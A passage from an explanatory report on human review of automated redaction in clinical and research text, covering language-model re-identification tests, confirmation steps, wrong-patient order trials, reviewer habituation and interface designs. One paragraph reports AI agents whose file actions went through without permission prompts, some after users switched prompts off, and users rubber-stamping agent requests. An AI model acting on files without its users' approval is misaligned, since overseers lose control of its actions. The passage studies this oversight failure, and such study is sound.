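After dealing with the direct identifiers, the reviewer needs to reread the whole document, because checking flags one by one will not catch details that identify someone only in combination. On this second reading, the reviewer needs to ask whether the recipients could work out who the text is about, or something private about that person. The organisation has to tell reviewers who the recipients are, what they are likely to know, and which facts must stay for the text to be useful. Without those instructions, each reviewer will apply a different standard.

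A language model can help by trying to identify the person and listing the details it used. The reviewer can then remove or generalise whichever of those details matters least to the record. For Ellen Parkinson, "retired" would probably serve the record as well as "retired harbour pilot". Baroud and colleagues also think language models may be more useful for testing anonymised text in this way than for labelling phrases, although the models they tried were small. A model's failure to identify the person is only weak reassurance, since another model might succeed.

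The choice of model affects privacy, because text sent to an outside service may still identify someone. In the Singapore tests, the best model with up to 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card, had a group score of 24.2. GPT-5.6 Sol, which runs on its provider's servers, scored 75.4. Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used redaction tool, found less than 1% of the planted phrases.

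Training narrows the gap. After training on 3,500 of the messages, a model with only 4 billion parameters scored 79.8, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.6 on the same test. But the same generator produced the training and test messages. When tested on 20 texts by real people, the small model found part of the marked evidence in nine to 12 of them, while large hosted models did so in 17 to 19. A hospital would have to test such a model on its own notes before relying on it.

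A reviewer who reads one document carefully can still miss an identifying combination of details spread across several. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* describes clinicians who leave names out of each question to a chatbot but disclose more about the patient as the conversation goes on. Details can also accumulate when a hospital divides many notes about one patient among different reviewers before releasing them. One reviewer sees the occupation, another the accident and a third the rare diagnosis, but the recipient sees all three.

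## What confirmation steps do to error rates

A *confirmation step* is an action that the software requires before it accepts a redaction or a document, such as a click, a re-entry, a delay or a second person's approval. No published experiment appears to have compared error rates in redaction with and without confirmation steps. The best evidence comes from hospital ordering systems. In a randomised trial reported in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013), a one-click check of the patient's identity cut orders for the wrong patient by 16%, and making clinicians re-enter the patient's details cut them by 40%.

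Those clinicians knew which patient they meant, so the confirmation step could remind them to compare that patient with the one on the screen, but a reviewer who has overlooked an identifier has nothing to compare. Confirmation steps should therefore help with slips, such as exporting the wrong file, but they will reduce misses only if they make someone read the unflagged text.

### What each step can catch

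In the invented note about Ellen Parkinson, the detector wrongly flagged "Foley" and left "NRH", "Tess" and the pager number unmarked.

| Step | What the reviewer has to do | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each flag | Decide on every flag | False flags such as "Foley", and flags that cover only part of a name |
| Approving all flags at once | Click once | None, unless the reviewer looks through the flags first |
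| Signing off the document | Declare the text ready for release | Any error, if the reviewer rereads the text |
| Re-entering information | Type something, such as the patient's name | A wrong file, and missed copies of the name if the software then searches for it |
| Enforced delay | Wait a few seconds | Slips that a second look would reveal |
| A second person's approval | Get a colleague to agree | Any error, if the colleague reads the text |

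*Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) describes an interface in which researchers vote a language model's annotations up or down one by one. The model's instructions included looking for identifiers that an earlier redaction had missed, but someone who only votes sees just the ones the model found. In Ellen Parkinson's note, such a reviewer would go from her name to the record number to the date with no reason to stop at "NRH".

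Approving all flags at once doesn't change the detector's recall. Rejecting flags in bulk is riskier. For example, if a reviewer decides that "Parkinson" means the disease and removes the flag throughout a collection, they expose every patient with that surname.

Reviewers sign off on the whole document, so in principle they can catch a missed identifier such as "NRH". But the software records only the click, and a reviewer can click without rereading anything. If reviewers typed the patient's name from the record's header, the software could find copies of it that the detector missed. This would not help with "Tess", a name that isn't in the header.

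### When approving flags lowers recall

As the first section showed, review adds a share (1 − r)c of all identifiers and wrongly removes a share rw, where r is the detector's recall, c the reviewer's catch rate and w the wrongful removal rate. Review therefore lowers recall when rw is larger than (1 − r)c, or

**w > c(1 − r)/r**

The table gives this break-even value of w for a range of detectors and reviewers. The 1.0% in the middle is for the first section's example, where the detector has 98% recall and the reviewer catches half of the misses.

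| Detector's recall | Reviewer catches 10% of misses | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 5.6% | 8.9% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| 98% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.08% |

If reviewers only approve or reject flags, they can't catch identifiers the detector missed, and every correct flag they reject lowers recall. They may still improve the text by restoring drug names and diagnoses that were flagged by mistake. That could justify a small loss of recall for a research dataset shared under contract, but probably not for a public release.

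The Singapore experiment on indirect identifiers was far past the break-even point. Its reviewers recovered two of the 32 groups the model had missed, so they would have broken even by removing 2.1% of the correct ones, but they removed 14.9%. Reviewers should do much better with names and record numbers. The British clinicians always agreed on whether a word was an identifier once someone pointed it out, so most wrongful removals of direct identifiers are probably slips. But none of the clinical studies described so far reported w, and at 98% recall even a 1% slip rate matters.

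The same formula shows what an extra step is worth in an existing review. If the step changes w and c by small amounts, recall changes by

(1 − r) × (change in c) − r × (change in w)

At 98% recall, a one-point drop in the percentage of correct flags that reviewers remove protects as many identifiers as a 49-point rise in the percentage of missed identifiers that they catch. This suggests asking for confirmation when a reviewer removes a flag, rather than when the reviewer accepts one. In a collection with 10,000 identifiers, a detector with 98% recall and 90% precision produces about 10,900 flags, about 1,100 of them false. A reviewer who removed only the false flags would see about 1,100 prompts, rather than one for each of the 10,900 flags. No one seems to have tested this arrangement, and it would not help reviewers find identifiers the detector missed.

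### Evidence from wrong-patient orders

Clinicians sometimes enter computer orders for tests and drugs in the wrong patient's record. Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three groups and analysed 901,776 ordering sessions. The first group worked as usual. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, the second group saw the patient's name, gender and age and clicked once to continue, while the third had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen opened.

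The researchers counted *retract-and-reorder* events, in which a clinician cancels an order within ten minutes and places it for a different patient within the next ten. In an earlier phase of the study, they confirmed that 170 of 223 such events (76%) were wrong-patient orders.

Two later non-randomised studies tested similar steps. *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) covers five emergency departments where clinicians had to confirm the patient's identity after a 2.5-second delay. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes one department in the Bronx that required initials and year of birth.

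| Study | Step | Comparison | Fall in retract-and-reorder events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelman and colleagues | One click | Randomised control group | 16% (95% interval 2–28%) |
| | Re-entry of initials, gender and age | Randomised control group | 40% (29–50%) |
| Green and colleagues | Confirmation after a 2.5-second delay | Before and after, with inpatients as a control | 30% at first, 25% after two years |
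| Bronx emergency department | Re-entry of initials and year of birth | Before and after | 35% over eight weeks |

In the randomised trial, re-entry clearly reduced errors more than a single click did. Re-entry takes longer, requires more effort and makes the clinician produce the answer instead of recognising it, and the trial can't show which of these differences could explain the result. Green and colleagues combined their delay with a confirmation, so their study can't isolate the effect of waiting.

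The outcome measure has a more serious limitation. It counts only errors that clinicians caught themselves, as explained in *Automated Retract-and-Reorder Measures to Improve Medication Safety*, from AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality. A clinician who has just confirmed the patient's identity may feel surer of it and be less likely to notice a mistake afterwards, so the count could fall even if errors didn't. Adelman defends the measure in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Do Electronic Health Records Cause Patient Mixups?*, arguing that near misses are frequent and follow the same pathway as the errors that cause harm.

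The true benefit may also be larger than the trial's estimate. If about a quarter of the events were not wrong-patient orders, and the steps had no effect on those, re-entry must have prevented more than half of the real wrong-patient orders that clinicians would have caught. I expect re-entry to reduce errors of this kind, but its exact effect is uncertain.

As another safeguard, US guidance from 2016 recommended letting clinicians open only one patient's record at a time. In *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026) explain that the revised version dropped this advice because a randomised trial and several weaker studies found that the limit did not reduce wrong-patient errors, and because clinicians worked around it by borrowing colleagues' log-ins or giving orders verbally.

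Showing people the right information sometimes reduces errors without any extra step. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers more than 2.5 million orders and reports fewer wrong-patient orders when the patient's photograph was on the screen, even though clinicians didn't have to click anything. The study was not randomised, so patients with photographs may have differed from those without.

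The closest equivalent in redaction to a wrong-patient order is releasing the wrong file, such as the original instead of the redacted version. The person exporting the file knows which version they want, just as the clinician knows which patient they mean. Making that person type "redacted", or the recipient's name, might well prevent some of these mistakes. The ordering trials give little reason to expect that a similar step would help with "NRH", because the reviewer never meant to redact it.

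### Getting used to the prompt

People who see the same prompt all day may stop reading it. Green and colleagues' results are fairly reassuring, since most of the reduction in errors remained after two years. Clinicians looked at the dialog for 4.2 seconds on average, longer than the required 2.5 seconds.

Reports from users of AI agents, which ask for permission before running commands or changing files, are much less encouraging. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 users said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them, actions went through without a prompt, in some cases because users had switched prompts off rather than answer hundreds in a session. In 31 reports, prompts showed a command but not what it would do to the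 files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

The difference may come from how often the prompts appear and how easy they are to answer. The emergency doctors saw one dialog per ordering session and could check a patient's identity at a glance. Approving flags one by one is closer in frequency to the agents' prompts. With a detector that has 98% recall and 90% precision, the Australian pathology reports would have about 20 flags each, so a reviewer with 700 reports would make about 14,000 decisions. Each flag is easier to judge than a computer command, but the correct answer would be yes about 90% of the time.

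*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. The share they approved rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. They wrote 22% fewer comments per review in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. The same projects' approval rate for human-written changes fell over those months, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient in general.

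Yu and colleagues think habituation fits the pattern best, but they had no measure of whether the agents' code was improving. A review that approves a change also needs fewer comments than one that asks for corrections, so the drop in comments may partly result from the extra approvals and not be separate evidence that people were reading less.

None of these studies randomly varied how many prompts people saw and then measured their errors, so they can't show how many prompts it would take before a redaction reviewer started clicking without looking.

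### When and how to ask for a sign-off

Asking for confirmation more often can save time in some tasks. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise AI agents on tasks with many steps. Confirming the work at selected points took 13.5% less time than confirming it only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. The researchers chose those points using a model that weighs the time each check takes against the time spent redoing steps after an error.

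Confirmation steps can keep an early error from affecting later work, but that benefit mostly wouldn't carry over to redaction, because missing a name on page two doesn't affect the review of page three. Requiring a sign-off on every page might still make reviewers look at pages without flags, or it might just add clicks.

A sign-off can also ask for specific checks. *Development and validation of a checklist* tested this on radiotherapy plans that software had generated, which makes it one of the closer comparisons to redaction. Eight physicists found 27 of 40 planted errors (68%) without the checklist and 35 of 40 (88%) with it. They always used the checklist second, so practice may explain part of the gain. In a second study, eight trainees without a revised checklist found 21 of 40 errors (53%), and six others with it found 21 of 30 (70%). That difference was not statistically significant.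 (The paper also gives an average of 2.9 errors per trainee without the checklist, which would mean about 23 errors, so the gap may be smaller.)

The radiotherapy checklist could help with omissions because it showed people where to look. A redaction checklist could likewise name the types of identifier that both detectors and people tend to overlook, such as hospital names, ID numbers and local abbreviations. A reviewer asked "Have you looked for abbreviations of the hospital's name?" might find "NRH", but would probably miss it if asked only "Is this document ready for release?" Interfaces can go further by making reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the machine's, an approach called *cognitive forcing*, which the next section covers.

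### A second person's approval

Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Policy required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses almost always complied, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases the check was *primed*, meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

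Where policy required a double-check, double-checking had no significant association with errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% interval 0.65 to 1.21). Nurses had skipped or only partly completed the check for just 231 doses, so a moderate benefit could have gone undetected. The study also provides almost no evidence about independent checks, since there were so few.

The check was optional for another 1,577 doses, and nurses did it for about a quarter of them. Errors were less likely in the doses they checked (odds ratio 0.71). Perhaps nurses treat a required check as a formality but use an optional one to find out whether the dose is right. But the study could not rule out that nurses who choose to double-check are also more careful in other ways.

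Staff may also sign after checking very little. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, staff carried out a median of one of the seven items in a double-check. Fewer than half checked the dose, the item checked most often.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip double-checking and how hospitals have tried to improve it. Common reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads, having no colleague available and a belief that the risk was low. They call the evidence that double-checking reduces errors insufficient. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* responds to an earlier review with the same conclusion and defends using independent checks selectively. Both positions are reasonable, because most of the evidence concerns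 checks that were not independent.

The distinction between primed and independent checks should also apply to redaction. The Australian annotator who checked a colleague's marks in 23 seconds per report was doing a primed check and could easily have missed what the colleague missed. A second person who reads the unmarked text independently can find more, as the earlier figures for pairs of readers show.

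The break-even condition also applies to the second person, the approver, with r now standing for recall after the first review. Suppose the first review has brought recall to 99% and the approver catches 10% of the identifiers still missed. Recall would then fall if the approver wrongly removed more than about one in a thousand correct redactions.

Some of those removals would come from disagreement rather than carelessness. In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) had 85 people redact passages from a range of documents. Two people who saw the same detail disagreed 18% of the time when the researchers considered it always sensitive, and 33% of the time when its sensitivity depended on context. Reviewers who share a written policy would presumably disagree less. An organisation could still let the second person add redactions freely but require both people to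 agree before removing one.

### Time and blame

Green and colleagues estimated that their dialog took 1.5 hours of doctors' time for every retract-and-reorder event it prevented. At 4.2 seconds each, that is nearly 1,300 dialogs. It took so many because the error was rare. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the rate fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders, and the dialogs added 2.1 minutes to a doctor's shift.

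Missed identifiers are much more common than that, so a step in redaction could be worthwhile with a far smaller effect. With a detector at 98% recall and a reviewer who catches half of its misses, the Australian reports would retain about 0.18 identifiers each. If a 4.2-second pause led the reviewer to find one in a hundred of those, it would prevent one leak in about every 550 reports, for a total of about 38 minutes of pauses. The main doubt is whether a pause would lead the reviewer to find any.

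Approving every flag takes more time. At two seconds each, 20 flags would take 40 seconds per report, while the two Australian annotators averaged only 56 and 37 seconds on an entire flagged report. The reviewer might find more missed identifiers by spending that time on the unflagged text. A second person's approval can take even longer. Westbrook and colleagues reported that double-checking a drug took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

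A confirmation step can also shift blame without improving the check. The software records that a named person approved the document. If a patient's name later turns up in it, the organisation can point to that person, even if the daily quota allowed them 40 seconds to read it. With two approvers, each may rely on the other. Zhao and colleagues see the same danger in double-checking, and note that studies often treat a documented second check as compliance, regardless of how well anyone did it.

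People can complete a confirmation step without doing the check it is meant to enforce. Weatherford and colleagues describe staff who scan a copy of a patient's barcoded wristband away from the bedside, so the system accepts an identity that nobody has checked. A reviewer who pastes the same text into a re-entry box for every document would similarly bypass the check.

The objection is strongest against a bare sign-off, because a reviewer can click without reading. It is weaker against re-entry, which reduced errors in a randomised trial, though those errors were of a different kind. A detailed record can also help an organisation judge its process rather than its staff. If the software logs every flag a reviewer removes, someone else can check a sample of the removals to estimate w. Estimating c requires an independent search of the unflagged text.

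An organisation that handles enough text could test a confirmation step directly by randomly assigning documents to review with or without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of missed identifiers that reviewers catch, each group would need about 390 identifiers that the detector had missed. If the detector has 98% recall and the text resembles the Australian reports, that means more than 1,000 reports per group, and more still if the misses are repeats of the same few names.

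## Interface designs that keep reviewers searching

Most confirmation steps come after the reviewer has finished reading, but the screen layout can affect the reading itself by changing which words are flagged, when the flags appear and how much effort it takes to mark something new.

Six designs might reduce the number of identifiers left in the text after review. No one appears to have tested any of them by counting how many of the identifiers missed by a detector are caught by professional redaction reviewers. The most similar experiments counted missed faces in video, wrong answers about food, and identifiers that people left in their own interviews. Other studies measured only whether users liked or trusted the design.

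| Design | What the reviewer sees or does | Error it targets | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low flagging threshold | More flags, including doubtful ones | Misses | Missed faces in video, and time |
| Answering first | Marks a clean page before the flags appear | Misses and false flags | Wrong answers about meals |
| Extra candidates | Doubtful or unflagged words in a separate style or list | Misses | The software's own recall |
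| Confidence scores and explanations | A score or a reason beside each flag | Mainly false flags | Wrong answers about meals, and trust |
| Decisions by term | One decision for every copy of a word | Repeated misses | No error rates |
| Easy addition | Marks a missed word in one action | Misses the reviewer has noticed | Usability, and identifiers left in transcripts |

### Lowering the flagging threshold

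Trained detectors usually give each candidate a score between 0 and 1 and flag the ones above a threshold. Suppose "Tess" scored 0.3 in the invented note about Ellen Parkinson. A threshold of 0.5 would leave the name unmarked, while a threshold of 0.2 would flag it, along with a larger number of ordinary words. At the lower threshold, the reviewer would only have to decide whether "Tess" is an identifier, without having to spot it first.

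The best evidence comes from video, where a single unblurred face can identify someone. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023), 78 professional annotators drew boxes around the faces in 24 half-minute clips. One group worked by hand. The other two corrected boxes from the same face detector, set to a threshold of 0.8 for one group and 0.01 for the other.

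| | By hand | High threshold (0.8) | Low threshold (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 of the machine's boxes | – | 93.4% | 90.9% |
| F1 after human correction | 94.5% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| Hours per clip | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

The low-threshold group started from worse boxes but finished 20% sooner than the high-threshold group and had significantly higher recall. The two groups ended with almost the same F1, so the low-threshold group's precision was presumably lower. That group seems to have left more false boxes in place, as South and colleagues' annotators did with false flags in text.

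The threshold may not explain the whole difference. In pilot tests, annotators had spent most of their time on a small share of bad suggestions, such as clusters of overlapping boxes and boxes that flickered on and off. For the low-threshold group, the team therefore wrote new tracking software that kept one box per cluster and dropped any that lasted fewer than ten frames. The high-threshold group used a standard tracker without this clean-up. An office that only lowered its detector's threshold might get more of these bad suggestions without the same benefit.

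Xu and colleagues chose a low threshold because people can improve precision with less effort than recall. An annotator can delete a false detection from a whole clip with two clicks, but has to draw a box around a missed face by hand and adjust it as the person moves. This part of the argument doesn't apply to text, where marking a missed name takes only a moment. Finding the name takes more work, because the reviewer has to read everything the detector left unmarked. A low threshold leaves fewer names to find in that text, but it doesn't make reviewers search it any harder.

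All three groups then annotated 12 more clips by hand. Novices in the high-threshold group were slower than those in the low-threshold group, and its experienced annotators found fewer faces, even though the high-threshold group had practised adding missed faces for two to three weeks. Xu and colleagues suggest that this group had come to accept the high-threshold detector's output as normal, though they also suspect that the standard tracker contributed. Either way, the result does not support the idea that a detector with more misses keeps people in practice.

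The likely gain for redaction depends on the catch rate, c, and the wrongful removal rate, w. A missed identifier has a chance c of ending up redacted, and a flagged one has a chance 1 − w. If a lower threshold raises the detector's recall by Δr and the reviewer's behaviour stays the same, final recall rises by

**Δr × (1 − w − c)**

In a collection with 10,000 identifiers, a threshold change that raises the detector's recall from 98% to 99% flags 100 more of them. If the reviewer catches half of the detector's misses and wrongly removes 1% of correct flags, they would have caught about 50 of those 100 anyway and will wrongly remove about one, so the net gain is about 49.

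A reviewer who has to reject many more false flags may start rejecting more correct ones too. If w rose from 1% to 1.5%, the whole gain would disappear. An office that lowers its threshold should therefore check a sample of the flags its reviewers reject, both before and after the change.

### Answering before the flags appear

Answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, meaning any design that interrupts quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions with explanations and was wrong a quarter of the time.

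In one forcing design, participants answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked for it. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

The AI's errors resembled a detector's misses. It failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing the one with the second most, but participants could still see the missed ingredient in the photograph.

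| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Would like to use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs restored a little under half of the accuracy that people had lost by seeing its suggestion. They did not change overall accuracy. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

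Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. On average, participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but the differences in liking and trust were small and not statistically significant. The pattern was clearer across individuals, as people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. An office that chose its redaction software based on reviewers' preferences could therefore end up with the version that leads to more missed identifiers.

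The benefit also varied with people's taste for mental effort, or *need for cognition*. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly increased the share of fully correct answers only among people who scored high on this trait. But high and low scorers improved about equally at picking the ingredient the AI had overlooked (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), the part of the task closest to finding a missed name.

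In redaction, answering first would mean that the reviewer marks a page without flags and then sees the detector's flags. The software could keep everything that she or the detector had marked and ask her only about flags on words she had not marked. In the earlier example, each pathology report had about 20 flags, two of them false. A reviewer who had already found 95% of the flagged identifiers would have only about three flags left to judge and far fewer chances to remove a correct one.

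Having reviewers answer before seeing the flags gives up most of the time that flags save. Reading from scratch took the Australian annotators over a minute longer per report than correcting flags. If answering first raised the catch rate from 50% to 80%, reviewers would catch about one more identifier in every nine reports, with roughly 11 minutes of extra work across those nine reports. That seems reasonable for a public release, but the rise to 80% is a guess.

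Two earlier findings raise doubts about having reviewers answer before they see the flags. Reviewers who know that flags are coming might skim the unmarked page, as people did with mammograms in Du-Crow and colleagues' eye-tracking study. Answering first can prevent deference to the detector, but it can't make difficult identifiers easier to see. In the Singapore experiment on indirect identifiers, reviewers answered first and still found very few of the groups that the model missed.

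### Showing doubtful and unflagged candidates

An interface can show doubtful items in a different style, such as a dotted underline, instead of lowering the threshold for ordinary flags. The language model in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* had an "Uncertain" category for such items, alongside "PII" (personally identifiable information) and "Not PII". The researchers who reviewed its output did not test whether the extra category helped them.

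Xu and colleagues tried something similar and dropped it. In their pilot tests, the software labelled each box "Certain" or "Uncertain", and annotators found the labels made the work more complicated and confusing. Annotators had to check every box regardless of its label, which may be why the labels didn't help. Labels might help text reviewers more if they marked words the reviewers would otherwise have skipped.

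The default action for a doubtful word matters more than how the word is marked. If the software redacts the word unless the reviewer releases it, a reviewer who ignores the underline loses a harmless word, but ignoring it may expose a patient if the software leaves the word in by default. Redacting by default is safer for privacy, but it can damage the record when many of the doubtful words are drug names or diagnoses.

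A second program can also look for what the first one missed. Zhang's *Improving Clinical Note De-identification via Post-NER Verification and Candidate Expansion* describes a system from Brown University in which a trained tagger makes the first pass. A language model then checks the tagger's flags, completes those that cover only part of an identifier, and searches the note for any identifiers still unmarked. On 500 synthetic notes, these steps reduced the share of missed identifiers from 29.75% to 11.59%. Some of the improvement may come from completing partial flags, because the scoring counted a partly covered name as a miss.

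Zhang's system also has a dashboard that shows the note with missed identifiers in colour. This can help an organisation improve its detector, but it requires an answer key, so it can't show a reviewer what the detector missed in a new note. The newly proposed candidates could help with a new note, though the reviewer would still have to find anything both programs missed.

Without a second model, the software could show a cruder list of every unflagged word that contains a capital letter or a digit. For Ellen Parkinson's note, the list would contain "MRN", "67", "NRH", "Daughter", "Tess" and "4417". Three of them are the identifiers that the detector missed. The list would be much longer and less useful for a report full of laboratory values, and it would never include "retired harbour pilot".

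### Confidence scores and explanations

Reviewers can use confidence scores to decide which flags to examine most carefully, but the scores don't help them find "NRH" or "Tess", because words without flags have no scores. Explanations have the same limitation. A note reading "flagged as a surname" could help a reviewer reject the flag on "Foley", but a missed name has no note.

Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants the AI's suggestion with an explanation, and showed others the same plus a line stating the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure. The extra line made no significant difference. Similarly, in the Glasgow experiment on government documents, confidence scores had no significant effect on reviewing speed.

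Even with explanations available, only 8% of people picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. Everyone who saw a suggestion could also see an explanation, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two or show that explanations do harm.

Explanations can increase confidence in software without improving its output. In *Examining the Effect of Explanations of AI Privacy Redaction in AI-mediated Interactions* (Kaushik, Sap and Onoue, 2026), 180 people exchanged messages with a simulated researcher while an AI removed private details from the replies. Participants rated the system as better at protecting privacy when it explained its redactions, and found explanations more helpful when it had removed a lot.

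These participants received redacted text without the originals, so they couldn't check for missed identifiers, and the study measured trust rather than accuracy. Explaining each redaction is useful to recipients, but if the explanations made reviewers more confident, they might search less.

### One decision for every copy of a term

Names often recur across a collection. *MARI* (Mostly Automated Redaction of Identifiers), a 2023 University of Chicago poster by Peterson, Zhao and colleagues, describes a prototype that handles this with two views. One goes file by file and shows each redaction in context. The other goes term by term and gathers the passages that contain the same word. The user can revise the software's decisions.

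Peterson and colleagues designed the tool after interviewing social scientists who wanted to share interviews and similar material. The poster contains a mock-up of the screen but no measurements of error rates or time.

Grouping could help most when the detector misses the same identifier repeatedly. Suppose it overlooks "Tess" in four places and the reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing each one. She would miss two of them on average. If the software searched for the name once she marked it, she would need to notice only one of the four, and her chance of doing that would be 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. The true chance is probably lower, because someone who reads past a name once is more likely to read past it again.

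The search should run automatically, since South and colleagues' annotators rarely used the search tool they had. An exact-match search for "Tess" won't find "Tessa", "T. Parkinson" or a misspelling.

Looking at a sample of the passages first may not prevent the bulk-removal mistake described in the previous section. Suppose "Parkinson" appears 200 times in a collection, 197 times as the disease and three times as a patient's surname. If the term view shows ten examples chosen at random, there is an 86% chance that all ten refer to the disease. If they do, the reviewer removes the flag from the whole group, which is right for 197 copies but exposes the patient in three passages she never saw. The software still records the decision as reviewed.

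Redactions can spread in the same way. Redacting "Foley" throughout a collection because one patient has that surname would also remove the word from every mention of a Foley catheter. That mistake is less serious, and the organisation can undo it if it keeps the originals.

When a reviewer marks a new identifier, the software can therefore apply the mark to every copy and let her undo the exceptions, but when she removes a flag, it should change only that copy, or at most the copies with the same wording around them, such as "Parkinson's disease". Reviewers also still need the file view, because a list of separate terms doesn't show which details about one person appear together.

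### Making a missed identifier easy to mark

Some tools let people reject the software's suggestions but not add to them. Saleheen, Noor and Sharma's *RedactoRestore* describes a browser extension that redacts a document before the user uploads it to ChatGPT or an online PDF editor, and restores the hidden details afterwards. The user sees a checklist of everything the software detected and ticks the items to redact.

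Twenty people each tried it on one of their own documents, an educational document and a financial one. Eight picked items from the checklist for at least one document, and the rest selected everything. They spent an average of 71 seconds examining the list and 25 seconds checking the redacted document.

Participants in the user study rated the tool 87.2 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, where anything above 80 counts as excellent. The study did not count what remained after redaction, so the high score is not evidence that people found the identifiers the detector missed. Saleheen and colleagues tested the detector separately on different documents and found that its recall was 37.5% on legal text, 61.5% on educational text and 89.9% on financial text.

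Several participants noticed the problem. One found that the tool had covered only part of the address on her CV, and others asked for a way to add items the software had missed or to adjust its sensitivity. Another wanted automatic word counts before and after redaction, to confirm that the review had been thorough. Those counts could help confirm that the software had hidden everything on its list, but they would not reveal a name that was never on the list.

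An interface can let reviewers mark a missed identifier in text by double-clicking the word. Reviewers of redactions don't need to choose a category, although research annotators usually do. Each extra menu is a reason for reviewers to let a doubtful word pass. Easy marking helps only if reviewers are looking for missed identifiers.

An experiment on interview transcripts suggests that many people won't look for identifiers unless something prompts them. In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), 188 people answered a chatbot's questions about using AI in job interviews. One group then submitted their transcripts unchanged, while a second could edit theirs freely. A third could also edit freely, but saw a wavy red line under each suspected identifier, with buttons to replace it with a label such as "[NAME1]", make it vaguer or ignore it.

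| | No editing | Free editing | Editing with flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 62 | 60 |
| Net change in identifiers | – | up 2.6% | down 41.2% |
| Identifiers left per message | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.107 |
| Messages edited | – | 24 | 148 |

Without flags, people mostly used the editor to correct typing errors, change answers or add details, and only seven of their 24 edits hid anything. With flags, 146 of the 148 edits replaced an identifier with a label or made it vaguer, the two actions that the software offered. Participants in both groups felt about equally in control of their privacy and equally confident about what they had shared, although the group with flags had removed far more.

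The experiment shows that flags prompt people to act on the flagged words, but provides little evidence that they searched the rest of the text. A language model also appears to have counted the identifiers. If so, any identifiers it missed are absent from both the flags and the results, and the true reduction could be smaller than 41.2%.

People who edit their own words also have a different task from professional reviewers. They know which details are true, who "Tess" is and what they are willing to reveal, so they may leave an identifier in deliberately. Li and colleagues designed the tool to let them do this. A hospital reviewer has to follow a policy on behalf of a patient who isn't there, and often can't tell whether a name belongs to a relative or a nurse. Reviewers have a stronger duty to search than the participants did, but they read hundreds of documents about strangers and know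 less that would help them spot what the detector missed.

Interfaces can also make searching easier by showing less text at a time. To limit fatigue, Brynjólfsson and colleagues had people redact passages of about 25 lines, with the surrounding text still visible. On average, people redacted 89.4% of the items the researchers considered always sensitive. No comparison group worked on whole documents, so it is unclear whether the shorter passages helped.

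## Choosing what people read and estimating what remains

Many organisations have far more pages than their staff can read, so they have to choose which documents people will check and estimate how many identifiers remain in the collection afterwards. Reviewers remove more identifiers per hour when they read the documents most likely to contain missed ones. But those documents are not typical of the collection, so an organisation also needs a random sample if it wants to state how accurate its redaction is.

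### Which documents to read

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 reports like the Australian ones. A detector with 98% recall would miss about 0.37 identifiers per report, or 3,700 in all. At the pace the first Australian annotator reached with flags, reviewing every report would take about 154 hours. A reviewer who caught half of the missed identifiers would leave 1,850 in the text. Full review still removes the most identifiers, and it is the sensible choice for a public release or a small collection.

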